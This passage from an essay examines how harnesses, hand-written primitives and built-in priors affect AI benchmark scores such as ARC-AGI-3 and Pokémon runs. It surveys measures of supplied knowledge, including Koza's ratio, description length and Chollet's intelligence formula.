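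All three winners of the second interim prize built on the Duck, and according to Faisal, Tufa Labs won the contest in December with 72.56 percent. ARC Prize uses its fully private games for the contest, so a system prepared for this type of game can do well on games its designers never saw. The foundation concluded in the spring that results with such harnesses do not carry over. That was too strong, though the contest provides no evidence about other types of tasks.

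It is hard to say which parts of such systems matter. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard. Its agents test ideas with short series of moves and save confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs in files. Frieder credits many complementary design and training choices, not any single component. Lencevicius cites another competitor who added layers one at a time to a harness based on the Duck. With almost every layer, the harness scored at or below its starting point, within the variation between runs. The two reports are compatible if each part adds little by itself or works only in combination with others.

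### Pokémon and the problem of comparing models

Pokémon games became an informal test of agents in 2025 because finishing one takes many thousands of moves. Anthropic streamed Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing Pokémon Red, and the model spent days stuck in a cave early in the game. That May, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, which is nearly the same game, but this doesn't by itself show that Gemini was the better player.

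Joel Zhang, an independent engineer, built the Gemini harness. It extracted information from the game's memory, kept a text map of the places Gemini had visited, and offered specialised helpers for finding routes and solving boulder puzzles. Claude had no such map. Zhang gave Gemini no walkthrough, but he told it that it had to talk to one character twice to get a key. He warned viewers against comparing the two models directly because they had different tools and information. Nobody had run Claude in Gemini's harness or Gemini in Claude's, so nobody could tell from the streams how much of the difference came from the model.

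Later runs relied less on such help. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, with a harness that gave it only images. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, mentions that Claude Fable 5 beat the same game with a harness that took screenshots. These set-ups are more alike, but both models finished the game, so completion no longer separates them.

An experiment on ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the choice of harness can distort comparisons between models. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra on the 25 public games. When each model ran in its own company's coding agent, Opus scored 44.3 and Terra 4.6. In a shared harness designed for visual games, Opus scored 43.3 and Terra 21.1. The shared harness barely changed Opus's score but more than quadrupled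 Terra's, which cut Opus's lead from nearly tenfold to about twofold.

### Harnesses that agents improve

Wang and colleagues mainly studied harness evolution, in which an agent rather than a person revises the harness. The agent repeatedly reads records of earlier attempts, changes the prompts, tools or memory, and tries again. Developers had reported large gains from this, but they usually measured those gains on the same tasks that had guided the revisions, and didn't check how well the agent would do if it used the same amount of computation just to make more attempts.

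Wang and colleagues added both controls on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. Three models averaged 68.2 percent with the starting harness. With a budget of five rounds and no access to the tests that check the answers, the average rose to 72.3 percent when the models made five separate attempts and chose the best, and fell to 67.4 percent when the researchers evolved a shared harness.

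They then let the agent revise its harness on 45 tasks with the tests available, used ten more tasks to pick the best version, and tried that version on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2 percent both before and after the revisions. As with the 142 functions that Wind wrote for the first ARC contest, revisions that fit known tasks did not necessarily help with new ones, though here an agent made the revisions.

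The games gave a different result. The agent could revise its harness during play, separately for each game, and the budget was 2,000 moves whether or not it used them to improve the harness. The numbers are average scores on the 25 public games:

| What the agent could change | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, only try again | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Its memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Its memory, skills, tools and other parts | 77.5 | 38.2 |

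With full freedom, Opus improved on 19 games and did worse on four. Terra's score on TR87 rose from 11.8 to 100. BP35, where Opus 4.6 had scored zero with the earlier harness, stayed hard, and neither model scored above 8.8. The tools the agents wrote included one that compares two successive screens.

Wang and colleagues suggest that Terminal-Bench left little room for improvement because a plain harness is already enough for most tasks the models can solve. The games were new to the models, left more room for improvement, and gave detailed feedback. Another difference is that a revised harness had to work on other tasks in Terminal-Bench, while in the games it only had to help with later levels of the same game.

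Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a system of this type that saves useful routines as it plays. In earlier tests on Pokémon Red and Emerald, the system started with no memory or hand-made tools and reached early and middle milestones about as efficiently as a hand-made harness. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it scored 20.54 percent on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, and 62 percent of its moves came from saved routines.

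Hermes, another agent harness, scored 8.25 percent with the same model, although it cleared 70 levels and Continual Harness cleared 64. Hermes kept writing useful programs and then throwing them away. On the levels it finished, it averaged 15.3 times as many moves as a person, against 1.48 times for Continual Harness. A level that takes 15 times the human number of moves earns less than half a percent. Continual Harness gave up on a level after five times the human number, and Hermes did not. This explains some of the difference in the averages but hardly affects the scores, because such slow wins earn so little.

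A routine that an agent writes while it plays an unfamiliar game is part of its performance, as a person's notes would be. People still designed the general-purpose system that saves and revises the routines. If developers let an agent tune its harness on a benchmark's tasks and then report the score on those tasks, the result is task-specific overfitting, even though no person wrote the changes.

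### Notation that the model invents

GPT-6 Astra also made its own representations. ARC Prize found that it wrote its notes for the games in a compact shorthand. In one game it planned a sequence as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for the colours of two mechanisms. Other notes recorded which cell to click for each operation, or the player's position and direction. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2 percent some weeks earlier, also translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections.

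When ARC Prize let Astra run code, Astra wrote small libraries of programs for individual games. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote a route finder first, then a program for combat, another for the patrols, and a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a notepad.

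Amarel reformulated the river crossing himself and left open whether a program could do something similar. According to Newell, an investigator also chose the problem space in every one of the early successes. The Standard harness gives Astra 4,096 coloured cells, and the model works out that the game consists of a hub and some mechanisms of various lengths. Brooks accused researchers of doing this abstraction for their programs, but here the system did it and deserves the credit.

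Credit is sometimes harder to divide between the model and the software. Schema's designers chose the form of the representation, a program that simulates the game, and left the model to fill in the rules. The Standard harness only gives the model the option of keeping notes, so the shorthand is Astra's own choice. Astra learned about coordinates, algebra and programming in training, but that knowledge is general, and nobody needed to know the games to supply it.

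It is unclear how much the notation contributed to the score. In the Standard harness, notes are also the model's only long-term memory, and Astra did much better in the Provider Adapter, which doesn't ask for notes, so the notation may have helped mostly as a way to remember. An evaluator could test this by giving Astra's notes on a game to a weaker model. If the weaker model played well, finding the representation would have been the main difficulty. If it still failed, most of the credit would belong to Astra's planning with the representation.

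In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), who has argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world, welcomed the result but said the key question is how robust the ability is. ARC-AGI-3 can test this only partly, because its games have fixed rules and definite goals. If the rules changed or the goal were open to interpretation, a notation that worked at the start could stop working, and the agent would have to notice and replace it.

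## Can the supplied knowledge be measured and subtracted?

Removing a primitive or a harness and rerunning the system shows how many points the system loses on one benchmark. Points on different benchmarks have no common scale, so nobody can tell whether the 142 grid functions of the 2020 ARC winner helped more than the features chemists designed for predicting mutagenicity. Several researchers have therefore proposed general measures of supplied knowledge. A good one would let an evaluator subtract the designers' contribution from a result.

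### Koza's ratio

John Koza proposed an "artificial-to-intelligence ratio", or A/I, for genetic programming. Sipper, Azaria and colleagues restate his definition in *Designing an Evolutionary Strategizing Machine for Game Playing and Beyond*, where A is what the automatic method delivers and I is the intelligence a person supplies to apply the method to a particular problem.

Koza gave A an outside standard. *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (Koza, 2010) counts a result as competitive with human work if it meets any of eight criteria, such as matching a patented invention or holding its own in a contest against people, and lists 76 such results. For I, *Introduction to Genetic Programming* (Koza, 2004) names five things a person must prepare before a run: the inputs, the functions, the measure of success, settings such as population size, and the rule for stopping.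 Neither the criteria nor the five preparations give a numerical value for A or I, so nobody can calculate the ratio of A to I.

The ratio can still rank two methods that produce the same result. Koza compares two programs that designed a Yagi-Uda antenna, a row of parallel rods like an old rooftop television aerial. The first program's user decided in advance how many rods of each type to include, that all would be straight and parallel, and that only one would connect to the power source. The program chose only the lengths and spacings. Koza's own program drew antennas with commands for a moving pen and arrived at all the features that the first program's user had fixed in advance.

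So A is the same and I is smaller, but it is hard to say by how much. The pen commands include ones that draw a straight wire, shift the pen sideways and repeat a pattern, which makes rows of parallel wires easy to draw. Similarly, the functions Koza lists for designing an industrial controller include a gain, an integrator and a differentiator, the three components of a standard controller patented in 1939.

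### Counting in bits

Description length gives both contributions the same unit. Balogh (2026), in *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?*, states the formula, which he credits to DreamCoder:

total = L(library) + Σ L(program | library)

L is a length in bits. The first term is the length of the primitives, and the second is the total length of the solutions written with them. DreamCoder uses such a sum to select new primitives, but an evaluator can also use it to measure how many bits of primitives people supplied.

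In the earlier example, one extra primitive cut the candidates from 390,625 to 36. Picking one item out of n takes log₂ n bits, so the search had to supply 18.6 bits without the primitive and 5.2 bits with it. The primitive saves 13.4 bits per task, so the designer supplied about 72 percent of the bits needed to pick out each solution.

The designer also has to pay for the primitive. Suppose it stands for seven of the eight original steps. Each step is a choice among five primitives and costs 2.32 bits, so the definition costs 16.3 bits, once, however many tasks use it:

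| Tasks that use the primitive | Total bits without it | Total bits with it, including the definition | Definition's share per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.6 | 21.4 | 16.3 |
| 2 | 37.2 | 26.6 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 186 | 68 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 1,858 | 533 | 0.16 |

For a single task, defining the primitive adds more length than it removes from the solution, as expected if the designer had written down most of the answer. By the hundredth task, the added length per task is negligible, and the primitive counts as general knowledge about that kind of task.

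For tasks that don't use the primitive, the wider choice at every step adds 2.1 bits to an eight-step solution. If the primitive helps fewer than about one task in eight, the library is better without it.

The same method gives a rough estimate for Johan Sokrates Wind's program, the 2020 ARC winner. The program chose among about 400 million sequences of functions, so its search supplied at most 29 bits per task. Wind's functions took 10,000 lines of code. At 20 bits a line after compression, a deliberately low guess, they come to 200,000 bits. The program solved about 390 tasks on the hidden and public sets together, so each task's share is about 510 bits. If only the 21 or so hidden tasks it solved count, the share is about 9,500 bits. On either count, Wind supplied nearly all the information in the solutions.

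The count covers only what appears in the library. Balogh used description length to test a list of about 11 basic actions that the AI researcher Roger Schank wrote by hand in 1972, such as transferring possession or moving from place to place. His system started from four generic operations and built more specific ones when they paid for themselves. In one example, an operation for "someone now has something that someone else had" costs five units to define and saves one unit each time, so it breaks even after five uses and is well ahead after 110. (Balogh calls these units bits, but here they count the parts of a definition. His final comparisons use real probabilities.)

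On two collections of everyday events, Schank's list could explain 10 and 31 percent of the events, and the learned library explained all of them. Complete coverage was guaranteed because the four starting operations can express any change, so the gap is weaker evidence against hand-chosen primitives than it looks. The most common learned operations concern what people want and feel, but Balogh had already written "wants" and "feels" into the format when he converted the data, and the total doesn't include that work.

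Any count in bits also depends on the language used to write the definitions. But once that language is fixed, an evaluator can already use description length to measure the knowledge supplied to any system whose primitives are explicitly listed.

### Chollet's formula

François Chollet, who created ARC, wanted to measure learning ability apart from what a system's makers had given it. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that developers can "buy" any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account priors, experience and the difficulty of generalizing. The formula is:

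I = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ Pr(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as solving a task, and ω is the value the evaluator places on solving it. The sum runs over the training sequences C that bring the system to that level, weighted by their probability, so a system that reaches it only some of the time receives partial credit. The other three terms use Kolmogorov complexity. S is the shortest program that solves the task, H(S) is its length, and H(S | x) is the length still needed when x is given.

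- P, the priors, is [H(S) − H(S | initial system)] / H(S), the share of the solution that the system contains before training.
- E, the experience, adds up the new and relevant information in each training step and divides by H(S).
- GD, the generalization difficulty, is H(S | training solution, initial system) / H(S). The training solution is the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly, and GD is the share of S still missing for someone who has both that program and the initial system.

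Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is also "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearest one labels −0.1 correctly. The generalization difficulty is above zero because the shortest program that fits the known points fails on the new one.

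These invented numbers show how the terms interact for three systems that reach the same skill on the same task:

| System | P | E | GD | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared by hand | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Fast learner | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Slow learner | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.32 |

For the first two systems, P and E add up to 1, because whatever part of the solution the designers didn't build in had to come from training. The denominator therefore doesn't distinguish them. The hand-prepared system scores lower because its built-in knowledge leaves little to generalize. The slow learner's experience exceeds 1 because the formula counts information again if the system didn't learn it the first time.

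The formula describes the problem well, but nobody can calculate it for a real system, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. Program length also doesn't account for running time. A very short program could play perfect chess by following every line of play to the end, but no computer could finish running it. Chollet measures only how efficiently a system uses information, and mentions that computation, time, energy and risk could be added. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critique in dialogue form, questions whether intelligence is only the efficient acquisition of skills, but accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is one sign of intelligence.

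Chollet concedes that fully quantifying prior knowledge is "generally impractical." He recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, on tasks that nobody could prepare for.

### Tasks the developers have not seen

The second half of that advice depends on the distinction between system-centric generalization, in which a system handles situations it has not met before, and developer-aware generalization, in which it handles situations that neither it nor its developers have met. Chollet points out that the two are the same if the developer counts as part of the system.

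By this distinction, the 40 percent that Wind's program scored on the harder public tasks is a system-centric score, because the program had not seen the tasks before but some were already familiar to Wind. Only its 20.6 percent on the hidden tasks is close to being a developer-aware score.

Testing on hidden tasks removes the advantage of knowing particular tasks, so nobody has to calculate and subtract it. This is the most usable of Chollet's ideas, and many benchmarks already apply it. However, developers can still prepare for the type of task.

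ARC Prize tries to prevent this with its rule against special preparation, but it largely has to trust companies to comply. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that the foundation gives the models no tools, but a company's model may use its own without the foundation seeing. The foundation also expects commercial models to absorb the best ideas from harnesses, as OpenAI's o1 did with step-by-step reasoning, which began as an outside technique. Once those ideas are built into a model, an evaluator can no longer switch them off to see what they contributed.

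### An agreed set of core knowledge

People also bring a great deal of knowledge to a test, so it would be unfair to demand that a machine start from nothing. Chollet's answer is to grant both sides the same starting knowledge and write it down. He takes the list from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology about what human infants are born with:

- objects hold together, persist, and act on each other only by contact
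- some things are agents that pursue goals
- small numbers can be compared, added and subtracted
- space has distances, directions, insides and outsides

Test tasks should then require nothing that people learn later, such as language, arrows or chess. Chollet argues that the list of innate knowledge can't be very long, since evolution passes on information slowly and only about stable features of the world. A machine that starts with less knowledge than this is at a disadvantage, and one that starts with much more shouldn't take the test.

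The list is a convention, and it has already changed. Chollet's 2019 version includes numbers and arithmetic. The version in *ARC-AGI-3* leaves them out and adds gravity, momentum and bouncing. It also excludes keys, flowers and the convention that green means "go". Chollet acknowledges that psychologists haven't settled what infants know.

A deeper difficulty is that the line between knowledge and ability is unclear. Chollet's list of priors leaves out those about how to learn, because he regards them as the intelligence he wants to measure. But he says in a footnote that the brain's machinery for navigating a flat space could count as either knowledge or ability. An evaluator should subtract it if it is knowledge but give credit for it if it is ability.

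Adults also bring acquired skills that no list of prior knowledge can remove. For example, a person who has played video games knows to try each key and see what moves, which helps in ARC-AGI-3 even though its games contain no familiar symbols.

### The priors of a pretrained model

Language models break the rule about similar priors, since they start with far more than core knowledge. If the initial system is a network with billions of parameters, nobody can list what it contains. Counting the parameters doesn't help much, because Chollet's P counts only relevant information, and the parameters for ARC are mixed with those for French grammar. Even the raw count depends on what the evaluator includes. For example, the published sizes of small recursive models leave out a large table.

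An evaluator can estimate how much of a solution a model still lacks, though. If one in n of its attempts produces a correct program, finding one takes about log₂ n bits of search. In Hernandez and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o, given only examples, solved the greatest common divisor problem in 95 of 100 attempts and Fuel Cost in 2 of 100, which leaves less than a tenth of a bit of search for the first and 5.6 bits for the second. The model evidently started with nearly all of the first solution or worked it out from the examples.

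The estimate can't distinguish a stored answer from a general method that derives the answer quickly, because both bring the missing bits close to zero. To separate the two cases, an evaluator needs other evidence, such as a rewriting test or new tasks built on concepts absent from the training data.

### How different are two games?

A measure of overlap between tasks would help show how far knowledge of one task could help with another. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a test for keeping its games distinct. If a single program could solve two games and still be at least 50 percent shorter than two separate solutions joined together, the games were probably too similar.

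The threshold is lenient. A program that solves both games also solves each one, so if its length is L, the shortest solution to each game is at most L long, and the two together are at most 2L. The combined program can therefore save at most 50 percent, and only when the same program is the shortest solution to both games. Ordinary programs are rarely the shortest possible, so their saving can be larger, but the rule still catches little except near-duplicates.

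For example, suppose one game needs 400 lines of code, another needs 600, and they share 300 lines. The combined program has 700 lines, which is 30 percent shorter than 1,000, so the games pass as distinct. Yet a developer who has written the 600-line program already has three quarters of the 400-line one.

A variant in Chollet's formalism detects such cases. It divides the program length still needed to solve the second task, given a solution to the first, by the full length of the second solution. Going from the longer game to the shorter gives 0.25, and the reverse gives 0.5. Evaluators can use either version now by substituting ordinary program lengths for the shortest possible ones, as long as the same people write all the solutions in the same language.

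### Data, labour and computing

Another approach is to list all the resources used to produce a result instead of computing a single number. Fernando Martínez-Plumed and colleagues argued in 2018 that reports of AI progress neglect most of these resources, which include data, expert knowledge, human oversight, software, computing, hardware and development time. They proposed counting a system as an advance if it does something that no existing system does as well with the same amount or less of every resource.

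Researchers have tried this on DeepMind's Go programs, among others. The first AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games. A 2017 successor learned by playing millions of games against itself instead. Listing the human data and computing each program used shows that computing had replaced human data, which playing strength alone would not show.

Such lists require no theory, and any developer can publish one today. Parts of the practice are already in use. ARC Prize plots scores against the cost of a run, and Gideoni and colleagues gave each method they compared a budget of 20 dollars per problem. *ARC-AGI-3* instead reduces data, time, computing and risk to one quantity, the number of moves in the game. This makes it easy to compare models with people, but it leaves out the human labour that went into a system.

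Human labour is also the hardest input to record meaningfully, because hours are a poor measure of knowledge. For example, a one-sentence hint improved AlphaEvolve's result on Nikodym sets about tenfold. A useful account would include the text of such hints as well as the time people spent.

### Does it matter where the knowledge came from?

Sipper and colleagues think measuring the supplied knowledge is beside the point. They advise developers to give a machine as much human knowledge as possible and then ask whether it adds something meaningful. They write this condition as A − I ≥ Mε, where Mε is a "meaningful epsilon" that may be small, since a chess program only slightly better than the rest is still world champion. If supplying the knowledge makes a problem trivial, they argue, the problem "was probably not hard to begin with".

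That last step is wrong. The mutilated checkerboard is extremely hard for most SAT solvers, and colouring the squares makes it easy, so the person who thought of the colouring overcame a real difficulty.

Their own chess experiment shows how an evaluator might subtract the supplied knowledge. They evolved an endgame player from functions developed with strong chess players, one of them an International Master. The functions could detect pins, forks and a checkmate in one move. They also wrote a program called Master by hand, based on similar advice. Against Master, the best evolved player won 6 percent of its games, came out ahead in another 2 percent, drew 68 percent and did worse in the remaining 24 percent. By that comparison, evolution added nothing to what people could do directly with similar knowledge. Drawing 72 percent of games against Crafty, a world-class program, looks more impressive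 but is a poorer guide to what the advice alone was worth.

The source of the skill does not matter to someone who only needs to win chess endgames, but it matters to anyone who wants to know how the method would do on another problem, because the chess functions will not apply there.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made nearly the opposite argument in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, he wrote, researchers built in their own understanding of the subject, which helped at first but later held back progress. As computing got cheaper, search and learning, which are general methods that could use more of it, overtook the systems built on that understanding. He wanted researchers to build in only the means of discovering knowledge.

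The evidence supports him on hand-written functions. Language models have far surpassed Wind's program on ARC, and Koza reports that genetic programming went from toy problems to patentable inventions as his computing power grew by five orders of magnitude. The evidence supports him less on knowledge in general. Many of the 76 results that Koza lists relied on representations that engineers in each field already used. Li and colleagues turned 160 hand-written seed programs into 400,000 training puzzles for ARC, so in their case more computing increased the effect of the human contribution.

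Bits give a rough idea of how long a built-in advantage can last against plain search. Each bit halves the search, which has the same effect as doubling computing power. If computing per dollar doubles every two years, the 13.4 bits from the extra primitive save about 27 years of waiting, and a 3-bit hint saves six. Cheaper computing would never let blind search find the 200,000 bits in Wind's functions, but models that learned from data made those functions unnecessary.
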